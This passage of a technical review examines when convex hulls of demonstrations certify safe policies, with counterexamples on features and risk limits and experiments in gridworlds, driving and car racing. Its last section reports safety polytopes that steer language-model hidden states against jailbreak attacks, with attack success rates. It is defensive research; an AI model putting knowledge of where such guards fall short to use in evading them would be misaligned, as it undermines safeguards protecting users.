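Obstacles with sharp corners violate the assumption for every $r$. A square pillar is not a union of discs, because no disc inside it reaches the corners. But a rule to stay at least 0.3 metres from the pillar satisfies the assumption with $r = 0.3$, because the forbidden region is the union of all discs of that radius centred on points of the pillar. The same holds for any minimum-distance rule and any obstacle shape, so an engineer who knows the required distance also knows a valid $r$.

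Checking the boundary alone does not establish r-convexity. Cuevas and colleagues distinguish r-convexity from the weaker *rolling condition*, which requires every boundary point of the forbidden region to touch some ball of radius $r$ inside that region. They give an example of a set that meets the rolling condition but is not r-convex. Some forbidden points then lie in no forbidden ball of radius $r$, and the safety proof does not cover them.

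The main drawback is that demonstrations must leave no large gaps. To certify an empty square with sides of length 4, the convex hull needs only the four corners. With $r = 0.5$, the r-convex hull needs 49 demonstrations on a regular grid and still has dents up to 0.13 deep along the edges. In four dimensions, the convex hull needs 16 demonstrations and the r-convex hull needs a grid of 10,000. Planning is also harder. *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function* (2019) warns that optimising over an r-convex hull or a union of balls can be difficult.

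### How fast the alternatives grow

The 2019 paper cites a rate of $k^{-2/(d+1)}$ for the r-convex hull, where $k$ is the number of random demonstrations and $d$ is the number of features, provided that a ball of fixed radius can roll along both sides of the safe set's boundary. The convex hull has the same rate for smooth safe sets, so the r-convex hull eventually grows as fast, although it certifies very little until the demonstrations are dense.

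For a union of equal balls centred on the data, the paper gives the slower rate $(\log k/k)^{1/d}$ for the error, measured as the largest distance by which the estimate and the true set differ. With two features, making the error ten times smaller takes about 32 times as many demonstrations for the hulls and more than 100 times as many for the union of balls. With four features, the factors are about 316 and more than 10,000.

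That statistical estimator shrinks its balls as data accumulate and may include unsafe points. The certified balls of radius $m/L$ do neither, but they have a similar growth guarantee. If a demonstration lies within $\delta/(2L)$ of a state with margin $\delta$, the demonstration has a margin of at least $\delta/2$, so its ball reaches the state. If demonstrations are spread fairly evenly, the largest gaps between them shrink at the rate $(\log k/k)^{1/d}$, and the uncertified strip along the boundary shrinks at least as fast.

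### Several convex hulls

Another repair is to divide the demonstrations among regions known to be convex and safe, and take a separate hull in each. The original proof then applies to each hull. For the disc, the regions can be the four half-planes above, below, left and right of the smallest square that encloses it.

The two straight-line paths from $(-2,0)$ to $(2,0)$ yield four hulls. Their union is the rhombus minus the square, which has an area of 3 out of the 3.21 that is safe. The hulls overlap where a path passes from one half-plane to the next, so the robot can travel all the way around the obstacle without leaving the certified set.

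To choose these regions, the engineer must know where the obstacle is. Sorting the demonstrations into upper and lower paths is not enough, because the hull of either path contains half of the disc. Peng and colleagues construct similar regions from a robot's current map. For each convex obstacle, they draw the tangent line at the point closest to the robot and keep the side that contains the robot. This half-plane is convex and excludes the obstacle.

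*Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026) starts from an expert that solves a separate planning problem for every combination of left and right choices, which gives $2^N$ problems for $N$ obstacles. Ten obstacles require 1,024 plans at every control step. To reduce this number, the paper trains a neural network to propose which side to take and solves only a limited number of the problems. The planner still enforces the constraints for the obstacles it selects, so the network never controls the robot directly.

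### Recent methods that learn nonconvex safe sets

*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) computes a safe set from recorded transitions (a state, an input and the next state) without assuming that the set is convex. It assumes a known Lipschitz constant for the system's dynamics, which limits how differently the system can behave near a recorded transition. The proof that a controller can keep the system inside the set relies on this limit. But the method takes the state constraints as given rather than inferring them.

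Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, build a region around visual demonstrations where a robot can see its goal and its policy can recognise the goal. They argue that a controller can keep the robot in this region if the robot can move in any direction and no new obstacle hides the goal. Their "execution guarantee" means the policy reaches its best attainable success rate there, which is weaker than a guarantee against collisions. The recovery controller raised one policy's success rate from 40% to 98% in a simulation and from 65% to 84% on a real robot.

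The printed formula for that controller has its inequality reversed. At the boundary, it allows velocities that point out of the region and excludes those that point inward, but the proof requires the opposite.

*DEMONSTRATE* (Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues, 2025) fixes the form of the constraint in advance, for example an ellipsoid around an obstacle. It learns the demonstrators' cost functions from runs that the obstacle does not affect, then uses near-optimal runs that avoid the obstacle to estimate a region large enough to contain it. The remaining safe set can be nonconvex, but its safety depends on the chosen shape and the learned cost functions. An error in the cost functions could lead the method to infer an obstacle from a harmless detour or to miss a real one.

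Neural networks can represent far more shapes. The classifier in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* and the neural constraints of Zhang and colleagues can learn that the two sides of an obstacle are safe and the middle is not. But fitting a classifier to examples does not prove that it classifies the points between them correctly.

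*TAIL-Safe* (2026) states this limitation. It learns a safety score for each state and action, limits how quickly the score can change (a Lipschitz bound), and steers the robot towards higher scores. It calls the resulting region an "empirical safe set" and does not claim to prove that the robot can stay inside it. The bound cannot prove this, because the learned score may be wrong.

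## Counterexamples with nonlinear costs and poorly chosen features

An engineer can sometimes change the coordinates instead of the shape of the certified set. Suppose a robot on a straight track must stay at least 1 metre from a post at position 0, so position $x$ is safe when $|x| \ge 1$. The demonstrations are at −2 and 2. Their hull is the interval between them, which includes the post. In the coordinate $x^2$, however, the safety rule $x^2 \ge 1$ is linear, and both demonstrations are at 4. Their hull is that single point, so it certifies only the positions −2 and 2.

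The certificate is now correct, but it covers much less. If someone also demonstrates position 1, the hull in $x^2$ runs from 1 to 4 and certifies every position between 1 and 2 metres from the post, including −1.5, which nobody has been near. Using $x^2$ alone means assuming that the two sides of the post are equally safe, so the certificate is wrong if there is an open manhole at −1.5.

An engineer who doubts the symmetry could keep both $x$ and $x^2$ as coordinates. Each position then lies on a parabola, and no point on a parabola is a weighted average of other points on it. The hull therefore certifies only the demonstrated positions, however many there are.

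Adding a feature cannot enlarge the certified set, because weights that reproduce a policy's values on all the features also reproduce them on any subset. Extra features therefore cannot make a correct certificate wrong, but they can shrink the certified set to almost nothing.

The most natural coordinates are not always suitable. Suppose a braking rule limits a truck's mass times the square of its speed to 1,600, in tonnes and km/h. A 1-tonne truck at 40 km/h and a 4-tonne truck at 20 km/h both just meet the limit, but their average, 2.5 tonnes at 30 km/h, exceeds it at 2,250. The rule is linear if the coordinates are the logarithms of mass and speed. The midpoint in those coordinates is 2 tonnes at about 28.3 km/h, which meets the limit exactly.

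### Average speed and the speed limit

For policies, a bad choice of features can break the guarantee even when every cost is a sum over time steps. Suppose speed is the only feature, the speed limit is 70 km/h, and two demonstrators drive steadily at 40 and 60 km/h. A new policy drives at 10 km/h half the time and at 90 km/h the other half. Its mean speed is 50 km/h, in the middle of the hull, but it exceeds the limit half the time.

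The safety theorem does not apply because the cost is not linear in the feature. The cost is 0 at speeds up to 70 and 1 above 70. If a linear function of speed (even with a constant added) is 0 at both 40 and 60, it is 0 at every speed, so it cannot be 1 at 90.

Mean speed still limits speeding a little. A car with a mean speed of at most 60 km/h can spend almost 86% of its time above the 70 km/h limit, by driving just over it and standing still for the rest. Adding the square of the speed as a second feature helps more. The demonstrators are then at $(40,\ 1600)$ and $(60,\ 3600)$, and the policy that alternates between 10 and 90 km/h is at $(50,\ 4100)$, well outside their hull. But a policy that drives at 50 km/h three quarters of the time and at 70 km/h the rest is at $(55,\ 3100)$, which lies in the hull. Raising the higher speed very slightly, with small adjustments elsewhere, gives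 a certified policy that speeds almost 25% of the time, which is the worst case for these two features.

Adding a feature that equals 1 when the car exceeds 70 km/h and 0 otherwise fixes the problem completely. Its value is 0 for both demonstrators, so no certified policy ever exceeds the limit. But the engineer has to know the limit to define this feature.

Lindner and colleagues use features of this kind in their driving simulation. Their nine features include the car's velocity and whether it is over the speed limit. The hidden constraint allows speeding in at most 20% of steps, which velocity alone could not express. They build the hull from only four features, which record driving too fast, driving too close to another car, colliding and leaving the road. The designers do not give the algorithm the thresholds, but they do tell it which four events matter. Lindner and colleagues name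 the need for suitable features as one of the method's main limitations.

An engineer who does not know the limit could instead record the share of time spent in each 10 km/h speed band. For any limit that is a multiple of 10, the time spent speeding is then linear in the features, because it is the sum of the shares in the higher bands. The hull now excludes the policy that alternates between 10 and 90 km/h, but it also excludes driving steadily at 50 km/h, because neither demonstrator used the band from 50 to 60. If the limit were 65, the hull would wrongly certify driving at 69 km/h because of the demonstration at 60, which is in the same band.

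### Occupancy measures as universal features

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the engineer can avoid choosing features by using the occupancy measure. Every cost that adds up over time steps is linear in it, including costs the engineer did not anticipate. The drawback is that the occupancy measure needs one coordinate for each state-action pair, as in the linear program in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025).

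Lindner and colleagues use these features in their gridworlds, where 100 cells and five actions give 500 coordinates. The flow equations, one for each cell, leave 400 of those coordinates free. The hull therefore has no volume, even within the set of achievable occupancy measures, with fewer than 401 demonstrations.

The hull also generalises less. If no demonstrator takes a certain action in a certain state, the coordinate for that state and action is zero throughout the hull, so no certified policy takes the action there. For example, if the demonstrators only turn left or right at a crossroads, no certified policy drives straight across. In an unchanged environment, every certified policy has the same expected costs and rewards as some mixture of the demonstrated policies, so a planner could do just as well by replaying whichever demonstration earns the most reward on the new task.

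Using fewer features admits more policies to the certified set because it ignores some differences between them. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the safe occupancy measures form a polytope, and that a policy's values on several objectives are a linear image of its occupancy measure. Feature expectations are also a linear image of the occupancy measure, and many policies can have the same feature expectations. Certifying all of these policies is valid only if the ignored differences do not affect safety.

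The driving simulation shows why an engineer might want to ignore some features. Three of the nine features record whether the car has reached its goal by turning left, going straight or turning right. In one test, the demonstrators only turn, and the program must then go straight. With all nine features, the coordinate for going straight would be zero for every demonstrator, so the hull would exclude every policy that reaches the new goal. Lindner and colleagues say that their method also works with all the features, but needs more, and more diverse, demonstrations to learn that the features it could have ignored are safe. Leaving out the goal features is reasonable because the designers know that going straight is not dangerous in itself, which the demonstrations do not show.

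### Limits on variance and on the worst outcomes

Even the occupancy measure is not enough when a rule concerns the distribution of a trip's total cost. For example, a fleet operator may want to limit how much the cost varies between trips, or how bad the worst trips are. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, find that a single reward for each state and action cannot express most risk-sensitive tasks, and the same difficulty affects these safety rules.

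A mixture of policies can exceed a limit on cost variance even when each policy satisfies it. Suppose one policy always has a cost of 0 and another always has a cost of 1, so each has zero variance. If the car follows one of them at random, with probability ½ each, the variance is ¼. In general, the variance of a mixture is the average of the policies' variances plus the variance of their mean costs, and this second term can push the total over the limit.

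Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, explain the problem using total reward, but it is the same for total cost $W$. The variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(W) = \mathbb{E}[W^2] - (\mathbb{E}[W])^2$$

The mean $\mathbb{E}[W]$ and second moment $\mathbb{E}[W^2]$ are linear in the outcome probabilities, but the variance is not, because it subtracts the square of the mean. The achievable pairs of mean and variance therefore need not form a convex set, while the achievable pairs $(\mathbb{E}[W],\ \mathbb{E}[W^2])$ form a polyhedron.

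Using $\mathbb{E}[W]$ and $\mathbb{E}[W^2]$ as features does not make a variance limit convex. If the limit is $v$, the safe pairs satisfy $\mathbb{E}[W^2] \le v + (\mathbb{E}[W])^2$, and this region below an upward-opening parabola is not convex. The policies in the example are at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and their mixture is at $(½,\ ½)$, where the variance is ¼.

These features still give a weaker guarantee. If every demonstrator has variance at most $v$ and their mean costs differ by at most $R$, every policy in the hull has variance at most $v + R^2/4$. The certificate is therefore nearly correct when the demonstrators have similar mean costs. In the example, $v = 0$ and $R = 1$, and the mixture's variance equals the bound.

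Working with the second moment also takes a lot of computation, because the state must include the cost accumulated so far. With whole-number rewards between $-K$ and $K$ and a trip of $T$ steps, Mannor and Tsitsiklis need up to $2KT+1$ copies of each state. A grid of 100 cells with $K = 1$ and $T = 50$ then has up to 10,100 states. If the rewards are not whole numbers, the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the trip.

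Mannor and Tsitsiklis also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy meets given limits on mean and variance. In their construction, half of all trips end immediately with a total of zero. On the rest, the agent takes $n$ steps, adding or subtracting a given number at each. The variance is zero only if the additions and subtractions cancel, so finding such a policy means splitting the numbers into two groups with equal sums, a well-known hard problem.

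A variance limit is an odd safety rule because a policy that crashes on every trip can have zero variance. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that an agent that receives unexpectedly large rewards early on may then seek losses to keep the variance small.

#### Conditional value at risk

*Conditional value at risk*, also called expected shortfall or average value at risk, is the average cost over the worst outcomes, which make up a chosen share of all outcomes. If that share is one half, a policy that always costs 1 has a conditional value at risk of 1. So does a policy that costs 2 with probability ¼ and 0 otherwise, because its worst half is split equally between costs of 2 and 0.

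Their even mixture costs 2 with probability 1/8, 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 3/8. Its worst half consists of all the outcomes that cost 2 and three quarters of those that cost 1. The average over this half is

$$\frac{\frac18 \cdot 2 + \frac38 \cdot 1}{\frac12} = 1.25$$

so mixing two policies that just meet a limit of 1 breaks it.

Tselishchev (2019) proves in *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall* that the conditional value at risk of a mixture is never below the weighted average of its parts' values. The proof shows that the worst half of a mixture can draw unequally on the parts. Here it contains 75% of the outcomes of the policy that always costs 1 and the worst 25% of the other policy's outcomes, which all cost 2. These make up ¾ and ¼ of the worst half, so its average cost is 1.25. If the cut-off between the worst half and the rest were at the same cost for both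 policies, the mixture's conditional value at risk would equal the weighted average.

The convexity that textbooks attribute to conditional value at risk applies to portfolios, not to mixtures of policies. Holding half of each of two assets averages their losses in every scenario, so a gain on one can offset a loss on the other. Mixing two policies means tossing a coin and then bearing the whole cost of one of them. *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?* (Acciaio and Svindland, 2013) describes the coin toss as an additional source of risk and proves that, under standard conditions, the expected loss is the only convex risk measure that is also convex under this kind of mixing.

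#### Which risk limits survive mixing

A limit on a risk measure is preserved under mixing if every mixture of two policies that meet the limit also meets it, even if the measure itself is not convex under mixing. The *entropic risk measure*, $\gamma \ln \mathbb{E}[\exp(W/\gamma)]$, where $\gamma$ is a positive scale rather than a discount factor, is concave under mixing, as Acciaio and Svindland point out. But requiring it to be at most $c$ is equivalent to requiring $\mathbb{E}[\exp(W/\gamma)] \le \exp(c/\gamma)$, which is an ordinary limit on an expectation.

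| Limit on a trip's total cost | Two policies that meet it | Value for their even mixture | Does the limit survive mixing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean at most 1 | Always 1; 2 with probability ½ | 1 | Yes |
| Variance at most 0.1 | Always 0; always 1 | 0.25 | No |
| Average over the worst half at most 1 | Always 1; 2 with probability ¼ | 1.25 | No |
| Probability of a cost above 1.5 at most ¼ | Always 1; 2 with probability ¼ | 0.125 | Yes |
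| Entropic risk with γ = 1 at most 1 | Always 1; 2 with probability 0.269 | 1 | Yes |

*Risk Measures with the CxLS property* (Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues, 2014) identifies the convex risk measures for which mixing two equally risky positions leaves the risk unchanged. These are the generalised *shortfall risk measures*. Apart from technicalities, a limit of $c$ on such a measure means $\mathbb{E}[\ell(W-c)] \le 0$ for some increasing function $\ell$, so it is again a limit on an expectation. Among *coherent* risk measures, a popular class that includes conditional value at risk, only the *expectiles* have this property. An expectile is a kind of average that gives more weight to costs above it than to costs below it.

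The quantile, or *value at risk*, is not a convex risk measure, and *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) states that it is neither convex nor concave under mixing. A limit on the quantile is still preserved under mixing, because it only limits the probability of exceeding some cost. This can fail if the permitted probability depends on the size of the cost. *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (2026) reports that limits on these generalised quantiles are always preserved when the permitted probability rises with the cost, but that there are counterexamples in other cases.

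An engineer who knows that a rule limits conditional value at risk over the worst half, but doesn't know the limit, can use that quantity as the only feature. The highest value among the demonstrators is then a safe threshold, just as $x^2$ gave a safe threshold for the distance from the post. In the example, this certifies every policy with a value of at most 1 and correctly excludes the mixture.

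However, the planner can no longer use an ordinary CMDP. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) handles risk measures of the total cost by adding the accumulated cost to the state. After $t$ steps, this cost can be anywhere from 0 to $t$, so the planner must track a continuous variable even if the original problem has only a few states.

A cruder option is to limit the mean. If costs cannot be negative and their mean is at most $m$, the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes is at most $m/\alpha$. A hull that keeps the mean at or below 1 therefore keeps the average over the worst half at or below 2. A policy with a cost of 2 on half of its trips and 0 on the others reaches this bound.

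### The probability that a trip breaks a rule

A true mixture of policies that each satisfy a limit on the probability of a violation also satisfies it, but another policy with the same feature expectations may not. In the earlier example with two junctions, driver A cuts in only at the first and driver B only at the second, but their merged policy sometimes cuts in at both.

Letting the state record whether the car has already cut in fixes this. A and B are then always in different states at the second junction. The merged policy waits there if it has already cut in, as A would, and otherwise cuts in, as B would, so it cuts in exactly once on every trip.

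With such a record, the probability of a violation becomes an additive cost. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) uses this idea to write the probability of reaching a target set $Z$ as a linear function of occupancy measures. In its simplest form, the expression is

$$P(\text{reach } Z) = \sum_{i \in Z} \beta(i) + \sum_{i \notin Z}\sum_a \sum_{j \in Z} \mu(i,a)\,T(i,a,j)$$

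where $\beta(i)$ is the probability of starting in state $i$, and $T(i,a,j)$ is the probability of moving from $i$ to $j$ after action $a$. The measure $\mu$ counts visits before the system first reaches $Z$, without discounting. The second term is the expected number of moves into $Z$. Since a first arrival can happen at most once, this number is also its probability.

If $Z$ contains the states in which a violation has occurred, every policy in the hull of the enlarged occupancy measures is guaranteed to meet the limit. But each yes-or-no record can double the number of states, so tracking ten separate events can multiply that number by 1,024.

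### Hazards that no feature records

All of these repairs assume that the features record the relevant behaviour in some form. Suppose the features are speed and closeness to other cars, and all the demonstrators stop at red lights. A policy that runs red lights but slows down elsewhere can have the same average speed and closeness as one of the demonstrators. Any set defined by these two features contains either both policies or neither, so every hull that certifies the demonstrator also certifies the policy that runs red lights.

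More demonstrations cannot help, because the two policies remain at the same point. Optimization may even favor the unsafe policy. If a planner is rewarded for short journeys, it can save time by running red lights and use that time to drive more slowly, which keeps it in the hull. Slow human drivers may also be careful in other ways, but nothing in the planner's reward preserves that correlation.

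If the missing part of the cost is small, so is the possible violation. Suppose each step's cost is a weighted sum of the features plus an unrecorded part between 0 and $\eta$. A policy in the hull has the same recorded cost as some average of the demonstrators, and its total unrecorded cost can exceed that of the average by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the policy's total cost can exceed the threshold by at most 0.1. The bound is useful if the features are slightly inaccurate, but not if they omit red lights altogether.

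*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) studies the same mismatch for rewards. A learner that matches a teacher's average features may still perform badly if it observes fewer features than the teacher. The paper defines a *teaching risk* that bounds the largest possible performance gap, and gives an algorithm for choosing which features to add, for example by fitting more sensors to a car. Calculating the teaching risk requires the true reward, which the teacher knows. The equivalent calculation in constraint learning would require the true cost function, which nobody can supply.

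An engineer can still add features for suspected hazards, and some of these features need no extra demonstrations. If no demonstrator runs a red light, a feature that counts red-light violations is zero in every demonstration. Adding it therefore does not increase the hull's dimension, and it excludes every policy that runs a red light. But a feature that counts harmless events would do the same if no demonstrator happened to cause one. For example, if no demonstrator went straight at the crossroads, a feature that counts this would exclude every policy that does so. The engineer therefore has to judge which unseen events to forbid.

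## Experiments in gridworlds, driving, racing and language models

When the premises of the safety theorem hold, every policy in the hull is safe, so an unsafe one in a simulation means that the program has a bug or the measurements are inaccurate. Lindner and colleagues designed their tests of CoCoRL so that the premises hold. They wrote the constraints themselves, made every cost a weighted sum of features, and produced the demonstrations by optimising policies under those constraints. The tests are more informative about questions the theorem doesn't cover, such as how many demonstrations the hull needs before it contains a good policy, and whether a planner can find that policy.

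### Problems with one state

The simplest tests have one state, and each action is a list of $d$ numbers that also serve as its features. Only the first step counts ($\gamma = 0$). Lindner and colleagues drew the weights of each constraint and each demonstrator's reward at random from the unit sphere, set every threshold to 1, and found the best safe action exactly with a linear program. They repeated this with 100 random seeds for several values of $d$ and several numbers of constraints.

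CoCoRL never returned an unsafe action. It needed more demonstrations in higher dimensions, but not noticeably more when there were more constraints. Lindner and colleagues call this consistent with their convergence theorem, although the theorem's bound grows with the number of corners, and so with the number of constraints. The theorem counts any loss of reward, however small, whereas the experiment measured average reward. Every constraint in these problems touches the unit ball, so adding constraints tends to bring the corners closer together. A planner that lacks the best corner can then often use a nearby one that is almost as good.

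### Gridworlds

The gridworlds have 100 cells, and at each step the agent moves in one of four directions or stays where it is. Twenty goal cells give a reward of about 1, and four constraints limit how often the agent may visit ten other cells. The positions and thresholds are random, and Lindner and colleagues redrew any thresholds that no policy could meet. They ran 100 seeds with 26 different numbers of demonstrations in each of three settings: the original problem, new goals in the same grid, and new dynamics.

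CoCoRL's policies were safe in all three settings, and their reward approached that of the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. An idealised imitation learner, which stores the demonstrators' exact policies and replays the one that earns the most reward on the new task, did equally well in the first two settings, as linearity implies. When the dynamics changed, the imitation learner broke the constraints, as driver A did in heavier traffic.

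Lindner and colleagues also adapted inverse reinforcement learning in three ways:

- "Average" infers a reward for each demonstrator and adds the mean of these rewards to the new task's reward, in the hope that personal preferences cancel out.
- "Shared reward" splits each inferred reward into a personal part and a penalty common to all demonstrators.
- "Known reward" receives the demonstrators' true rewards and infers only the common penalty.

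The CoCoRL paper reports that none of the average, shared-reward and known-reward methods learned safe policies. But one of its plots shows the average and shared-reward methods becoming safe as demonstrations accumulate in the original setting, though with less reward than CoCoRL. The known-reward method earns a high reward and stays unsafe. All three used maximum entropy learning. In smaller 3 × 3 grids, versions that instead maximise the margin by which the demonstrations are optimal earned slightly more reward and were less safe.

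#### A puzzle in the test with new dynamics

In the third setting, the demonstrators' grid replaced 20% of their actions with random ones, and the new grid replaced none. According to the paper, the features were the full occupancy measure. With exactly those features, the hull should have certified nothing in the new grid.

Any point $\mu$ in the old hull satisfies the flow equations of the noisy grid. A policy can achieve $\mu$ in the new grid only if $\mu$ also satisfies the flow equations there. Let $P'(s' \mid s,a)$ be the transition probabilities without noise, and let $U(s' \mid s)$ be their average over the five actions. Subtracting one set of equations from the other leaves

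$$\sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\,P'(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{s} \mu(s)\,U(s' \mid s)$$

for every cell $s'$. The agent must therefore arrive in each cell exactly as often as if it had chosen its actions at random, which means that it visits the cells as often as a random walk does. Demonstrators who head for goals visit them more often than a random walk, and so does every average of these demonstrators.

The reported success must therefore come from coarser features or from a large tolerance around the flat hull. Features that count visits to each cell but ignore actions would be coarse enough, because the costs in these grids depend only on the cell, and a policy in the new grid can reproduce any old pattern of visits by randomising 20% of its own actions. An engineer who expects the dynamics to change should leave out of the features any detail that doesn't affect the costs.

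### Driving through an intersection

For a harder test, Lindner and colleagues used highway-env, a two-dimensional driving simulator with continuous states. The car approaches a four-way intersection and can turn left, turn right or go straight. Simulated demonstrators differ in their destination and in their preferences about speed and heading. Besides the 20% limit on speeding, the hidden constraints limit driving too close to another car to 20% of steps, being off the road to 10% and collisions to 5%.

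The collision limit is far looser than any real traffic rule. A policy that crashed once on every trip would still meet it if trips lasted 20 steps and each collision took up one step. A certificate means only that the policy meets these limits.

The hull used only the four features that appear in the constraints, so the premise about features held by construction. Each constraint also caps a single feature, which makes the true safe set an axis-aligned box. CoCoRL was not given this information, and a learner that used it would probably have needed fewer demonstrations.

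To search for a policy, the program samples settings for a driving controller with five acceleration parameters. It ranks them by how many constraints they violate, then by the size of the violations, then by reward. It draws new samples near the best ones and repeats the process. When the hull was small, this search sometimes found no policy inside it, and the program instead used a controller that stops before the intersection and receives zero reward.

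The designers knew that standing still was safe, but the hull does not always certify it. If the waiting car never causes any of the four unwanted events, its features are all zero. Since no feature can be negative, this point is in the hull only if at least one demonstrator's features were also all zero. The low violation rates with few demonstrations are therefore partly due to cars that never entered the intersection. Lindner and colleagues also checked the policies that the search found inside the hull, and all of them met the true limits.

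With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL earned a high reward. The convergence theorem does not cover this case, because it requires rewards that are linear in the hull's features, and the demonstrators' rewards depended on destination, speed and heading, which the hull left out. The result is therefore evidence that CoCoRL can be useful beyond the theorem's scope, but the evidence is limited to five random seeds and 30 different numbers of demonstrations per setting. Of the three domains, only this one required the program to estimate feature expectations from simulated trips, so errors in those estimates could have made the hull unsafe.

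The imitation learner earned more reward than CoCoRL in the original setting because it had the demonstrators' exact policies and needed no search. When all the demonstrators turned and the new task was to go straight, the imitation learner failed, while CoCoRL solved the task safely. In another test, the surrounding drivers were cautious during the demonstrations and aggressive afterwards. CoCoRL's policies remained safe, but the imitated ones did not.

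Inverse reinforcement learning produced policies with decent rewards that usually avoided crashes, since crashes also reduced the reward. But they violated speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. The violations became much more frequent on the new task, probably because the learned penalty no longer outweighed the new reward.

### Racing a small car

Rosolia and Borrelli (2019), in *Learning How to Autonomously Race a Car*, controlled a real one-tenth-scale car using hulls of recorded states as terminal sets, as in their earlier work. Six numbers describe the car's state: forward speed, sideways speed, rate of turning, heading relative to the track, distance along the centre line and distance from it. In these coordinates the edges of the track are convex limits, even on a bend. The controller is given these limits in advance, so the experiment does not test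 whether a learner can infer constraints.

The car began with two laps at a constant speed of about 1.2 metres per second. After that, the controller planned 12 steps ahead, or 1.2 seconds, and required each plan to end in a *local* hull. It built this hull from the two most recent laps, using the 20 recorded states from each that were nearest, along the track, to the plan's expected end. With only 40 points, solving for a plan took less than 10 milliseconds on average, compared with 90 milliseconds for an earlier version that approximated the safe set with polynomials.

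Lap times on an oval track and an L-shaped track fell until they settled after 29 laps. The car had learned to cut corners, brake just before a bend and accelerate out of it. Its sideways acceleration came close to 1 g, about the most the tyres could provide under the friction Rosolia and Borrelli assumed. They plot the lap times but don't list them, and they don't report how often the car left the track. Since they define an iteration as a successful lap, the curves could not show any failed attempts.

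#### What the proof no longer covers

The invariance proof requires linear dynamics, but a car near the limit of its grip is strongly nonlinear. Rosolia and Borrelli claim only that a suitable input exists if the system is linear, or if a linear model is accurate throughout the local hull. They estimated part of that model from recent driving data, so errors in the model could make a plan unsafe even if the plan satisfied every constraint.

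The local hulls create another gap, even with perfectly linear dynamics. Suppose the recorded states are evenly spaced along the track, and a plan ends at a weighted average of the 20 nearest states from one lap, with weight 0.1 on the first and 0.9 on the last. One step later, by the averaging argument, the end point moves to the same weighted average of those states' successors. This point is near the front of the group, so the next 20 nearest states include the last state's successor but not the first's. The new hull may therefore not contain the new end point, and the controller may have no valid plan.

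None of this means the controller was likely to fail. For the simulated car in their minimum-time work, Rosolia and Borrelli at least checked the averaging condition on random samples. The controller learned to finish a bend in 16 time steps, and did so again from each of ten different starting points. They also tested a simulated vehicle with speed-dependent acceleration, for which they had proved the condition, and the controller settled at 14 steps on that vehicle's separate task. The controller thus improved in much the same way whether the condition was proved, sampled or merely assumed. For the physical car, though, the evidence for safety comes from the test drives.

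### Safety polytopes in language models

In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) applied the geometric idea to language models. Each layer of a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*. Their method, SaP (Safety Polytope), treats a region bounded by flat facets as the set of safe hidden states. They were motivated partly by CoCoRL and partly by the hypothesis that language models represent concepts as directions in the space of hidden states.

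The facets come from examples that people or tests have labelled as safe or unsafe. Training penalises a safe example that violates any facet or lies too close to one, and an unsafe example that does not clearly violate the facet assigned to it. A small network, the *concept encoder*, converts the hidden state into features that are mostly zero before the facets are applied. If the next hidden state falls outside the polytope as the model writes, the program looks for the smallest change that brings it back inside, and generation continues from the altered state.

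Chen and colleagues tested this on three small models against nine kinds of attack, meaning prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. For each model, they trained the polytope on examples from the three attacks that worked best.

| Model | Successful attacks without SaP | Successful attacks with SaP | Test examples the polytope classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% | 0.3% | 91.2% |
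| Ministral-8B | 55.8% | 3.3% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% | 84.0% |

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed. An ordinary neural network with the same number of parameters as the polytope classified the test examples more accurately, scoring 97.3%, 92.9% and 87.6%, but steered the models away from harmful answers less effectively. The polytope's shape seems to help with steering in a way that classification accuracy does not measure.

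For Ministral, however, Chen and colleagues report that steering often produced incoherent text under attack. Incoherent text is useless to an attacker, so some attacks may have counted as blocked for that reason.

#### Two planes per kind of harm

In a July 2026 follow-up, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues asked how many facets such a polytope needs. They trained a separate classifier for each of the 14 kinds of harm in BeaverTails, a collection of labelled texts. With random starting directions, the best number of facets for Qwen2-1.5B ranged from 5 to 25. They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a list of 16,384 features, most of them zero, and chose the starting directions from clusters of unsafe examples. Two facets were then best for 10 of the 14 kinds of harm.

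On the larger Qwen3.5-9B, two facets were best for 12 of the 13 kinds with results. Uehara and colleagues summarise the accuracy as 96–99%, but the lowest figure in their table for the instruction-tuned model is 94.9%, for misinformation. For the base model, which has no instruction tuning, the lowest is 80.6%, for unethical behaviour without violence.

Another experiment used cones instead of facets. A text is unsafe if its features lie inside any of the cones, and training sets the angle between each cone's axis and its surface. At 90 degrees, a cone becomes a half-space and gives the same kind of boundary as a facet. At any smaller angle, the safe set is everything outside the cone, which is not convex. A clear advantage for narrow cones would therefore be evidence that the safe set is not convex in these features.

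When Uehara and colleagues trained one classifier for all 14 kinds of harm, cones classified 95.6% of test texts correctly and facets 94.0%. Of the 36 cones, 27 stayed below 90 degrees. This is only weak evidence that the safe set is nonconvex, because the facets' weight vectors differed in length, which gave some facets more influence than others during training. Uehara and colleagues attribute the facets' lower accuracy to this difference.

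The experiments did not include adversarial attacks. On 482 other prompts, Qwen2-1.5B blocked 82.4% of the harmful ones on its own and 84.1% with the polytope, but the share of harmless prompts that got through fell from 96.5% to 89.3%.

#### Why these polytopes are not certificates

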